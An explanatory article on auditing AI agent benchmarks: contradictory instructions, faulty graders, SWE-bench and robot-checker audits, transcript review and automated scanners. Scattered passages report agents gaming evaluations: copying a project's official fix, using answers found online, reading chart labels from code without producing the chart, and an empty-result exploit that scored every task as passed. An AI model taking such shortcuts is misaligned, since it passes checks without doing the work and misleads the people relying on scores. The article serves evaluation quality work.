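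The strictest of the four prompts told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The loosest told it to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which is a contradiction on these tasks. When the researchers dropped the demand to pass the tests, GPT-5 and o3 each still passed more than 85% of the time. Agents apparently treat visible tests as a requirement even when the prompt doesn't mention passing them.

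A prompt edit can therefore leave a benchmark's overall score unchanged and still reverse the results on its contradictory tasks, so rewordings need testing on those tasks specifically.

### How one contradiction can help one agent and hurt another

Anthropic advises that an agent that follows the instructions correctly should be able to pass every task. When an instruction conflicts with the grader, as on METR's threshold tasks, following the instruction can make the agent fail.

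A made-up example, modelled on ScienceAgentBench's task 12, shows how this affects two agents. The instruction asks for molecules as SMILES strings, but the grader looks for drug names. Both agents find the right drugs in 80% of attempts. Agent X writes SMILES strings 90% of the time and names otherwise. Agent Y pays less attention to the format and writes SMILES strings only 40% of the time. Assuming that an agent's choice of format has nothing to do with whether it finds the right drugs, the success rates are:

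| Grader | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only names, as found | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% |
| Accepts only SMILES, as instructed | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% |

The contradiction lowers Agent X's score by 64 points and inflates Agent Y's by 16. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks were like this and the agents were equal on the rest, Agent Y would lead by 2 points overall before the repair and trail by 2 points after it. On a leaderboard with closely spaced scores, that could move both agents several places.

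The other possible repair is to change the instruction to have the agents give names. Both agents might then approach 80%, but we can't predict that from the table, because a new instruction changes what they write.

The results from Ding and colleagues suggest that real agents differ this much. If the grader for the task with the banned `git reset --hard` command required the agent to run it, ChatGLM-4.6 would pass every time, and the six models that always obeyed the ban would fail every time. A grader that required the agent to respect the ban would reverse all of these verdicts. An average over several models could hide the effect completely, so the auditor should report the change for each model separately.

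### An accidental change to SWE-Bench Pro

Evidence from real evaluations is much less clear-cut. Zencoder, a coding-agent company, describes a bug in Harbor's adapter for SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that OpenAI no longer recommends. The bug leaked fail-to-pass tests, which fail before a correct fix and pass after it. The benchmark's standard task descriptions specify class names and interfaces in detail, because an otherwise correct solution would fail the tests if it named a class TextCA instead of TextCa. Zencoder describes the result of the bug as an accidental middle ground between these detailed descriptions and the brief request a colleague might write.

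The scores come from *The $20K Bug That Changed How We Think About Evals*, an unsigned account on a personal website. It reports that 15 models scored between 45% and 52% with the standard set-up and between 32% and 78% with the bug. It also reports that their ranking changed considerably. It gives the wider spread as 26 points, but the difference between 32 and 78 is 46, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The bug used up about $20,000 of a $50,000 evaluation budget before the team caught it.

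The bug is a case of missing and leaked information, and neither account shows that the agents received contradictory demands. According to the unsigned account, the bug showed the models the names of failing tests and left them with only minimal task descriptions. The leaked names could have helped some models while the shorter descriptions hurt others, which would widen the spread, but the published figures can't separate the two effects.

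Running the detailed and minimal descriptions, each with and without the leaked tests, would separate the effect of the description from the effect of the leak. Each of the four versions would also need repeated runs, because neither account reports how much scores varied between identical runs.

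## Check that the grader accepts correct work and rejects the rest

An auditor can test a grader without running an agent, by giving it finished work whose correct verdict is already known. Four tests cover most of what can go wrong, and the later ones take more effort:

| Work given to the grader | Correct verdict | What a wrong verdict exposes | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | A broken environment, or a grader that rejects its own author's answer | False fails on other correct solutions, and all false passes |
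| Nothing at all | Fail | A grader that the starting state already satisfies | False passes for partial or wrong work, and all false fails |
| A correct solution written differently | Pass | Checks tied to details of the reference solution | Details that both solutions happen to share, and all false passes |
| A plausible wrong solution | Fail | A requirement that the grader doesn't check | Other unchecked requirements, and all false fails |

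The SSH key task from Terminal-Bench's tutorial passes the first two tests despite its flaws. The third test exposes one flaw if the auditor submits a good key pair whose public key only its owner can read. The fourth exposes another if the auditor submits a key with a password. MedAgentBench's grader, which treats the harness's own success message as evidence of an order, would also pass the first two tests.

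A single run of the reference solution can miss an intermittent grader bug. If the grader rejects correct work 10% of the time, you need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection.

For the third test, someone who hasn't seen the reference solution can solve the task from the instruction alone. Their solution must still follow the instruction. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the instruction sets an answer format, an answer in another format is a real failure. For the fourth, the auditor can change the reference solution so that it violates one requirement at a time.

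### The agent that did nothing

A do-nothing agent passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues trace this to tasks that are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks for a ticket change that the rules forbid, and the agent is supposed to refuse.

A correct refusal leaves the bookings unchanged. An empty reply also leaves them unchanged, so the grader counts it as a success even though the agent hasn't looked up the ticket or applied any rule.

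Refusing a request and doing nothing leave identical data, so a stricter comparison of the final bookings wouldn't tell them apart. The grader needs other evidence, such as that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer the change isn't possible. Until the grader has that evidence, reports should show the do-nothing score next to every agent's score. Subtracting the do-nothing score from an agent's score would be wrong, because the GPT-4o agent must have failed some tasks that an empty reply passes.

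### Wrong work that looks right

KernelBench asks agents to write programs for graphics processors. Its grader runs each program and a correct one on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. Zhu and colleagues found that the inputs covered too few cases, which overstated agents' success rate by 31 percentage points. For example, the function ReLU returns zero for every negative number, so a test with only negative inputs would accept a program that always returns zero.

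Graders of text answers can have a similar problem. A grader that searches a reply for the expected answer can also accept a reply that denies that answer or lists every possible one. Various string-matching faults inflated results on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, by 5.2%. Two wrong answers worth trying first on such a grader are "not X", where X is the expected answer, and a list of all the options.

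### A perfect score on Terminal-Bench

In the blog series *Improving a Coding Agent Harness*, a developer describes a Terminal-Bench run in which a model small enough to run on a laptop scored 100% on ten tasks. The developer jokes that the benchmark gives every submission full marks. The fault was in the benchmark, but the developer deliberately triggered it through their own adapter.

Terminal-Bench's older harness passes an attempt if every test result it has read is a pass. An empty set of results meets that condition because it contains no failures. The adapter caused the harness to get an empty set on all ten tasks. The model also did some real coding, but in a separate folder that the grader never checked.

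An ordinary agent would benefit only if the harness happened to read no results, and the post gives no example of that. The same code also counts skipped tests as passes, a fault that is easier to trigger by accident. If a task's tests are skipped because a program is missing, the harness records the task as solved.

All four basic tests can miss the empty-set fault because their submissions normally produce test results. The auditor has to test the pass rule separately by giving it an empty set, a skipped test and the output of a crashed test script. Each should produce a fail or an error. According to the post, Harbor doesn't have the empty-set fault because it reads the verdict from a file, but the developer didn't audit Harbor for other faults.

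### SWE-bench Verified and the 138 hard problems

SWE-bench passes the first two basic checks by design, because its grader accepts the reference solution and rejects an unchanged project. Each task comes from a fix that an open-source project accepted, along with tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Other tests check that nothing else broke. But the project's developers wrote the tests for their own fix, so a different correct fix may fail.

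OpenAI tried to remove the worst cases in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how many bad tests got through. In this audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked every problem that an engineer flagged. They found material faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

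| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check for behaviour that nobody requested | 18.8% | In a task from the maths library SymPy, the tests cover three reported bugs and the description covers one |
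| Other | 5.1% | None given |

OpenAI says that at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. Its breakdown supports a slightly lower figure. Narrow and wide tests account for 54.3% of the audited problems, and OpenAI doesn't explain what was wrong with the other 5.1%.

OpenAI audited only the problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct work makes a problem look hard, so this selection will contain an unusually large share of bad tests. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is closer to a minimum than an estimate because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

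Choosing problems this way also hides false passes. If a test accepts wrong fixes, models tend to pass it, so the problem never enters the audit. The stricter tests that Dong and colleagues used on passing patches give a better idea of how common false passes are.

Bad tests can also favour models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. A model that worked only from the description would probably have failed this task even with a correct fix. That would make its false-fail rate higher than GPT-5.2's and could change their ranking.

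OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro

The recommendation lasted about five months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew it. An automatic filter had read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and had flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed in two ways:

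| Review of the 286 flagged tasks | Judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers for each task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% falls between the two. The other 445 tasks went through only the filter, so neither count includes defects the filter missed.

The 59.4% for Verified and the 30% for Pro aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of 138 hard problems and the second is a share of the whole public set. Known faults affect 16.4% of the whole Verified set and about 30% of Pro's, so Pro has the higher rate, although the first pair of figures suggests the opposite. Even this comparison is rough, because the audits chose their tasks differently.

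OpenAI sorts the defects into four categories. Overly strict tests require details that the prompt doesn't mention. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce but nobody could reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified called underspecified prompts "wide tests", a name that attributes the mismatch to the tests instead of the prompt.

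The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt in a task from the Open Library project. The prompt specifies one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

Low-coverage tests produce false passes, and the two reviews disagreed about how common they are. Low coverage was the engineers' most common choice of main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. The higher figure may be closer to the truth, because *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found lenient tests very common. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. OpenAI's filter looked at traces of failed attempts, among other things, so it could miss false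 passes, which leave no such trace. A random sample doesn't have that bias, though the audit's author relied at least partly on Claude to read the tests.

The same post describes a task from the project Flipt in which the reference solution was wrong because it made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test requires false. Flipt's developers later fixed the bug, but the old test remained in the benchmark. Since the reference solution passes that test and a correct solution fails it, only the third basic test exposes the problem.

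Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, had tried to prevent such defects. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes how experts wrote a list of requirements for each task and checked whether the tests were relevant and reliable. In October 2026 the page still didn't mention OpenAI's audit. A commenter on the independent audit had gone through the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The commenter wrote that raising the issue in the benchmark's repository had brought no reply.

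OpenAI released its reviewers' annotations with SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but it published no labels for individual tasks with either of its 2026 findings, as *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out. Anyone who wants to score an agent on only the sound tasks therefore has to repeat the review.

### Generating the hard cases for robot tasks

The third and fourth basic tests need someone to think of the right cases. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated that step for simulated robot tasks in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*. A robot benchmark's grader is a short program, called a success checker, that reads positions and contacts from the simulator. Developers often validate it by running a scripted expert, which is in effect the reference-solution test. This doesn't test how the checker grades a trained robot that stops early or finishes the job in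 another way.

The method, SimAudit, has four steps. The task "place object stand", in which the robot has to put an object on a stand, shows how they work:

1. A language model reads the instruction and writes down what must be true when the task is done. It then writes down, from the code alone, what the checker accepts. Here the checker requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the commands to both grippers to be "open". It never checks the object's height.
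2. The model compares the two descriptions and proposes up to four cases in which the checker should give the wrong verdict. One is an object that the robot holds above the stand without ever putting it down.
3. The model writes a short program that creates the case in the simulator and runs the original checker on it. The robot lifted a computer mouse over the stand and received the command to open its gripper. The checker reported success on the next step of the simulation, with the mouse still in the gripper 21 cm above the stand.
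4. A second model looks at pictures of the scene from several angles and decides whether the robot did what the instruction asked. It sees the checker's verdict but never the code, so the checker's logic can't influence its reading of the task.

The first model proposed 568 cases across 142 tasks in three benchmarks. The checker gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. After the second model's review and the removal of duplicates, Song and colleagues were left with 61 defects in 49 tasks, 40 of them false passes and 21 false fails.

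On RoboTwin 2.0, one of the three benchmarks, 91 cases reached the review step and yielded 31 distinct defects. Another 37 cases could exist only if the program teleported an object into place, and in 19 the pictures contradicted the claim or showed a reasonable success. An auditor who skipped the review and stopped once the checker had given the predicted verdict would have reported about three times as many defects as there were.

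Two human annotators confirmed all 61 defects that SimAudit reported and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases. SimAudit therefore raises few false alarms, but nobody knows how many defects it misses, because Song and colleagues didn't plant known faults for it to find. It cost $0.78 in model charges and took 18 minutes per task.

The mix of errors varied by benchmark. RoboCasa365 had one false fail and 17 false passes, often because its checkers accept too wide an area. For example, a straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it. RoboDojo had three false passes and nine false fails, all nine caused by requirements that the instruction doesn't state. RoboTwin 2.0 had many of both.

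Some of the false passes happen because the checker decides too early. In ten RoboTwin cases, it reported success while the robot still held the object. When Song and colleagues continued the simulation and opened the gripper, the object ended up in the right place every time. But the recorded episode is the same whether the robot was about to let go or would have held on and failed, so the checker has to wait before it decides. The repaired checkers require success to last for one second.

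Song and colleagues then scored recorded attempts by existing robot-control models with both the original and the repaired checkers. Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, the repairs changed between 3.1% and 5.6% of each model's verdicts. The largest change was 9.1% (10 of 110 attempts), for a model called VPP on RoboDojo. That test used only the 11 tasks with known defects, at ten layouts each, so the change would probably be smaller across the whole benchmark.

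The rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks, but on RoboDojo the repair narrowed VPP's gap to the leader from 5.5 points to 0.9, or a single attempt. Scores on individual tasks changed far more than the averages. In "click bell", the original checker accepts a gripper that stops just above the bell without touching it. Under the repaired checker, one model kept all its successes, another fell from 95% to 20%, and a third lost all of its successes.

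## Read transcripts to tell agent failures from evaluation failures

One task in OSWorld, a benchmark for desktop agents, concerns the computer's battery percentage. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that the task is impossible because the folder where Linux lists batteries is empty on the released virtual machine image. An auditor who reads only the instruction and the grader could easily miss this, but if an agent opens the folder, the transcript shows that it is empty.

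Transcripts can also reveal blocked websites, crashed tools, copied answers and refusals. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute ran nine model versions and collected 6,390 samples for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues note in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) that one model refused about 30% of the tasks through the tool meant for submitting answers. A success rate would count those refusals as ordinary failures.

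A transcript shows only the problems an agent ran into, and some of those look normal. For example, MedAgentBench's false success message reads like any other tool reply. So an auditor also has to test the tools and the grader directly.

### A procedure for reading

An auditor needs a random sample to estimate how often verdicts are wrong, and a targeted sample to find defects quickly. The random sample should include both passes and fails, and runs from every model and scaffold in the comparison. For the targeted sample, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests runs with error messages, runs that ended near a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps. These runs can't go into the estimate, because they probably contain more defects than the rest.

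Mohl and colleagues calculate that readers who catch 80% of defects can rule out a defect rate of 5% or more if they find none in about 75 transcripts. Estimating a rate below 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 transcripts. Both figures assume the transcripts are independent, so 75 attempts at the same few tasks would reveal much less than attempts at 75 different tasks.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs, and a reader needs all three. That means the instruction, the agent's actions, the tool results, any screenshots and the final answer or files. The auditor should hide the verdict, because someone who knows that the grader rejected a run may go looking for the agent's mistake. The reader decides whether the agent completed the task as instructed and notes the evidence. Only then does the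 auditor reveal the verdict:

| Reader's decision | Recorded pass | Recorded fail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed as instructed | Correct verdict | False fail |
| Not completed | False pass | Correct verdict, but the cause may still lie in the evaluation |
| Can't tell | Unclear | Unclear |

The auditor should settle on a list of failure causes before anyone starts reading. A workable list is agent error, refusal, grader error, broken task, scaffold or harness fault, shortcut, and unclear. If several things went wrong, the reader picks the earliest one that made the run fail. For example, if the browser crashes and the agent restarts it but then books the wrong flight, the cause is agent error, because the agent had recovered from the crash. Readers choose "unclear" when the transcript lacks the evidence to decide, so that they don't have to guess.

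Two people should label the same transcripts independently, using the same written definitions. The share of labels on which they agree can look impressive when most runs get the same label, so auditors also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each call 90% of failed runs agent errors and the rest evaluation errors. If they assigned those labels at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of runs. If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The readers can then settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third person, but the auditor should keep the original labels.

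### 150 failed runs from five benchmarks

The computer-use study followed much of this procedure. Its researchers drew 158 public transcripts that had been graded as failures, spread across several agents, and used eight of them to calibrate the labels. They ran no agents themselves.

Annotators first labelled each remaining transcript as a genuine agent failure, a grader error, a broken task or unclear. They then diagnosed what the agent did wrong, but only in the genuine failures, so that a benchmark's faults didn't count against the agent.

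GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labelled all 150 transcripts. They disagreed on 74, although only 11 of these disagreements concerned the first stage. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 transcripts and another 30 that the models had agreed on, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. When the groups agreed, their label was final, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. For the other 46 transcripts, the researchers used the models' shared label.

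| Benchmark | Tasks | Fails audited | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Desktop applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Self-hosted websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | Websites, using images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Business software | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | Questions on the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
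| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In total, 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0), 10.7% because of grader errors and 4.7% because of broken tasks. In one WebArena run, the grader rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. In an AssistantBench run, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks against each other. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 transcripts, which is consistent with a true error rate as high as 14%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of benchmarks, since the researchers chose how many transcripts to take from each, and 38% came from OSWorld.

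The annotators also knew that every run had failed, because the labels refer to the failure. They may have deferred to the grader or gone looking for its mistakes. Mixing in some passing runs and hiding the verdicts would have avoided both problems.

Among the 122 genuine failures, the most common diagnosis (29.5%) was that the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. The two models agreed only moderately on these diagnoses (a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.71 for the first stage), so the breakdown by diagnosis is less reliable than the count of wrong verdicts.

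Readers also need the screenshots. When the researchers removed them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and detected 8 grader errors, down from 14. Claude Sonnet changed 13 verdicts and detected 6 errors, down from 10.

### What the annotators' disagreement does to the estimate

All four annotators labelled the same 104 transcripts. Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the 104 fail verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one human group each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other human group judged 20.2% wrong. These rates can't be used as estimates for the full sample, because the 104 include every transcript on which the models disagreed.

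They do show how much the result depends on who reads the transcripts. The lowest and highest rates correspond to 8 and 21 wrong verdicts. If the labels on the other 46 transcripts stayed the same, switching from one annotator to the other would move the overall estimate by 13 out of 150, or 8.7 points. The published interval, 10.4 to 22.0, is 11.6 points wide and covers only sampling error, so the real uncertainty is greater.

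The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the 104 transcripts, with a kappa of 0.59. Each group disagreed with each model on at least 19 transcripts (18%). The models gave different verdicts on only 11, so each group must have disagreed with them on at least eight transcripts where they agreed with each other. This casts some doubt on the 46 labels that came from the models alone, though these are probably the clearer cases. An auditor with similar data should report the estimate from each reader's labels alongside the final estimate.

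### From wrong fail verdicts to the success rate

Suppose 40% of an agent's runs are recorded as failures and 10.7% of those are grader errors. The agent then completed another 0.40 × 0.107 = 4.3% of runs, so its success rate should be about 64.3% instead of the recorded 60%. The study's 95% interval for grader errors, 6.7% to 16.6%, gives a correction of 2.7 to 6.6 percentage points.

This calculation holds only if the audited fails are representative of all the agent's fails and none of its passes are false. If 5% of the passes were false, the corrected rate would drop by 3 points, erasing most of the gain. The computer-use study audited no passes, so it would be risky to assume they were all correct. Stricter tests on SWE-bench Verified found a median false-pass rate of 17.7%. At that rate, false passes in this example would outnumber the grader errors among the fails by more than two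 to one.

Broken tasks need a different correction, because nobody knows whether the agent would have completed a working version. The simplest is to exclude them. If 4.7% of the failures come from broken tasks, excluding them removes 1.9% of all runs and raises the corrected success rate from 64.3% to about 65.5%.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's log inspection

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard based on 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The team searched 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find behaviour matching a written description. They looked for six things, including tool failures, broken instructions, shortcuts and environmental barriers such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

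The inspection exposed a data leak in an agent from tau-bench's official repository. The agent shows the model some solved examples before each task, and the example file contained tasks from the test set. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on the runs and had to discard the results. Comparing the example file with the test set beforehand would also have exposed the leak, at almost no cost.

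In one AssistantBench evaluation, agents received contradictory instructions. The benchmark told them to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold told them to return some text and set a success field to false. Some agents followed the scaffold and explained why they were abstaining, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

In eight AssistantBench cases, an agent found the benchmark's answer online, in a published copy of the dataset or a research paper, though not every agent used it. On CORE-Bench, some agents read a chart's labels in the plotting code and never produced the chart. An auditor who reads only the transcripts of failed runs would miss any of these runs that the grader passed.

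Kapoor and colleagues report environmental barriers in roughly 40% of failed tasks on the three benchmarks left after they dropped tau-bench:

| Benchmark | Failed tasks with a barrier | Successful tasks with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |

The evaluation did not necessarily cause 40% of the failures. On AssistantBench, the definition of a barrier includes giving no final answer, so successful runs could hardly have a barrier. On SciCode, more than a quarter of successful tasks also had a barrier. On CORE-Bench, some barriers may be part of the test, because agents are supposed to install missing software themselves, as Mohl and colleagues point out. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that removing a barrier might only reveal the agent's next error.

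They also checked samples of flagged transcripts by hand and found that 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the benchmark. These checks covered the searches for broken instructions and for agents verifying their own work, but not the search for barriers. Because they looked only at flagged transcripts, they also can't show how many cases the tool missed.

### Runs that the grader never scored

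*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026), a later audit of the same leaderboard, found a fault that this inspection had missed. It compared two scaffolds on tau-bench's airline tasks. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the general-purpose scaffold succeeded 30% of the time, and the scaffold written for the benchmark was 13 points ahead.

Tau-bench grades a conversation only if it ends with the agent calling a particular tool or the simulated customer replying with a stop signal. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before either happened. The harness therefore graded only 51% of the general scaffold's runs and recorded the rest as failures, while it graded 98% of the other scaffold's runs. When Liu applied tau-bench's own rule to the ungraded runs, the general scaffold's success rate rose to 43% and the gap closed.

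Most of that gain came from tasks on which the reference solution only reads the database. An agent passes those tasks if it changes nothing, but this was also true under the other scaffold. On tasks that require a change to the database, the pass rate rose from 28% to 33%. In all 23 runs of these tasks that went from fail to pass, the agent had made the required change.

Kapoor and colleagues had searched only the runs of benchmark-specific scaffolds, so their sample excluded the general scaffold's runs. Counting how many runs reached the grader for each scaffold would have exposed the problem without anyone reading a transcript.

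Liu also found that the leaderboard's records mix the grader's actions with the agent's. To work out the correct final state, tau-bench replays the reference solution in the environment the agent used, which adds the solution's steps to the list of actions. The leaderboard stored the whole list as the agent's actions. This affected 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record contains the complete reference solution.

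Anyone reading one of those 58 records would think the agent had done everything right. To find out who took each action, Liu compared the recorded actions with the tool calls in the model's raw replies, and other auditors can do the same. Deleting the last few actions is not enough, because the grader's actions are sometimes in the middle of the record. Liu missed 73 such runs at first by checking only the end of each record.

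The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced both findings and posted warnings dated 5 October 2026, but left the archived records unchanged. Anyone who downloaded the records earlier may never see the warnings.

### Tools for searching transcripts at scale

Several tools can now search more transcripts than people could read. Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout runs "scanners", which use a language model or a text pattern to look for problems such as misconfigured environments and refusals. It accepts transcripts from several logging systems and can compare a scanner's output with human labels. The AI Security Institute helped build Inspect Scout and has since introduced Transect, an open-source tool for following an agent's work and checking interpretations of it against the transcript.

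Mohl and colleagues tested four Inspect Scout scanners on five benchmarks, each with two models. They compared the flags with human labels:

| Flaw | Caught by GPT-5.4 | False alarms | Caught by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had access to the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Answer format unclear | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
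| Tool failure | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

The false-alarm columns cover transcripts without the flaw and give the share that the scanner flagged anyway. Tool failures were rare, so even with an 11% false-alarm rate, only 16% of GPT-5.4's flags for them were correct. Many of the wrong flags came from CORE-Bench, where the scanner's prompt didn't mention that installing software was part of the task. Describing the benchmark's intended difficulties in the prompt might prevent some of these errors.

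The figures are uncertain. Only ten of the transcripts that people checked contained a confirmed tool failure. The human readers could also see the scanners' output while labelling, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they are. The readers often disagreed about what counted as a flaw.

Even so, the scanners found problems a small random sample could easily miss. On one SWE-bench Verified task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. Scanners are best used to choose transcripts for people to read, along with a random sample of those the scanners didn't flag. Automated audits that combine transcripts with a benchmark's files can give a model some of the context these scanners lacked.

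Some searches don't need a language model. The computer-use study suggests a script that looks for repeated actions that don't change the screen. These were the most common kind of agent failure in its sample. The study didn't test the script, and a slow-loading page could trigger a false alarm.

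## Use language models to audit a benchmark's files

A language model can also read the files that define a task and look for places where they disagree. This static audit needs no agent runs, so maintainers can do it before anyone publishes a score. The model's findings are only suspicions, though, so someone has to check them.

Recall is the share of real defects that an audit finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real defects. Both are hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the defects in any benchmark.

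### BenchGuard puts the whole task in one prompt

For each task, BenchGuard, which Tu and colleagues released in April 2026, gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the grader and a description of the environment. The prompt then takes the model through six steps:

1. Work out from the instruction what the agent has to produce.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line, and compare its input files, method and output with the instruction.
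3. Trace the grader, and check that it tests what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid form of the answer.
4. Look for missing information in the instruction. The model should ignore details that an agent could look up, such as column names, and report choices that it couldn't infer, such as a statistical threshold.
5. Check the environment for wrong paths, missing software and similar problems.
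6. Merge findings that a single repair would resolve, split those that need separate repairs, and write the report.

Each finding includes a file and lines of code, a suggested repair, a severity, and a confidence between 0 and 1. BenchGuard drops findings with a confidence below 0.3. The confidence scores aren't calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean nine in ten such findings are real.

The prompt instructs the model to classify a defect as an instruction defect if it could belong to either the instruction or the reference solution. A high count of instruction defects in the model's report is therefore partly due to this rule.

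### Twelve confirmed defects and 24 expert revisions

Tu and colleagues reported 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, including the wrong file name and the check for drug names, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12. When five models audited the files, Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 defects and the other four models found 7 each. Together, the five found 11.

These figures don't measure recall independently, because the list of 12 came from BenchGuard's own audit. A defect that none of the models can detect would not be on the list. They do show that one run of a single model can miss defects that other runs find.

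BIXBench is a better test because experts had already identified the 24 issues for the models to find in the 50 audited tasks. A match is exact if the model identified the same root cause as the experts, and partial if it flagged the right area.

| Auditor | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial | Findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
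| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

Using several models helps, since the five together matched 20 issues exactly and the best one matched 13. Requiring at least three models to agree loses that gain, because only 11 issues had exact matches from that many. A maintainer therefore shouldn't discard a finding just because only one model reported it.

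A language model decided which findings matched, and people checked the exact matches by hand. When two other models judged the matches instead, the total fell from 20 to 19 with one and 17 with the other. The test also provides little evidence about defects in graders, because none of the 24 issues was in a grader.

Tu and colleagues say the experts worked independently of BenchGuard, but the revised tasks come from Phylo, a company where several of BenchGuard's authors work. A test on revisions from an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

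### Two missing samples, and 272 unmatched findings

One BIXBench question asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly between groups. The reference solution drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the instruction doesn't mention this. An agent that analyses all the samples can therefore get a different answer and fail.

All five models flagged the dropped samples, but the experts hadn't. Tu and colleagues suggest that the solution's author had a methodological reason for removing them. Even if so, the agent can't know that it should remove them too.

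Because the experts' list doesn't include this problem, the scoring counts all five findings as unmatched. Treating every unmatched finding as a false alarm would therefore underestimate precision. But most of them were much weaker, as Tu and colleagues found when they sorted all 272:

| Kind of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaint about the grader with no demonstrated effect on scores | 112 |
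| Dispute over a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request to state something the harness already supplies | 44 |
| Valid clarification that doesn't affect scoring | 44 |
| Contradiction between files that could change the answer | 24 |
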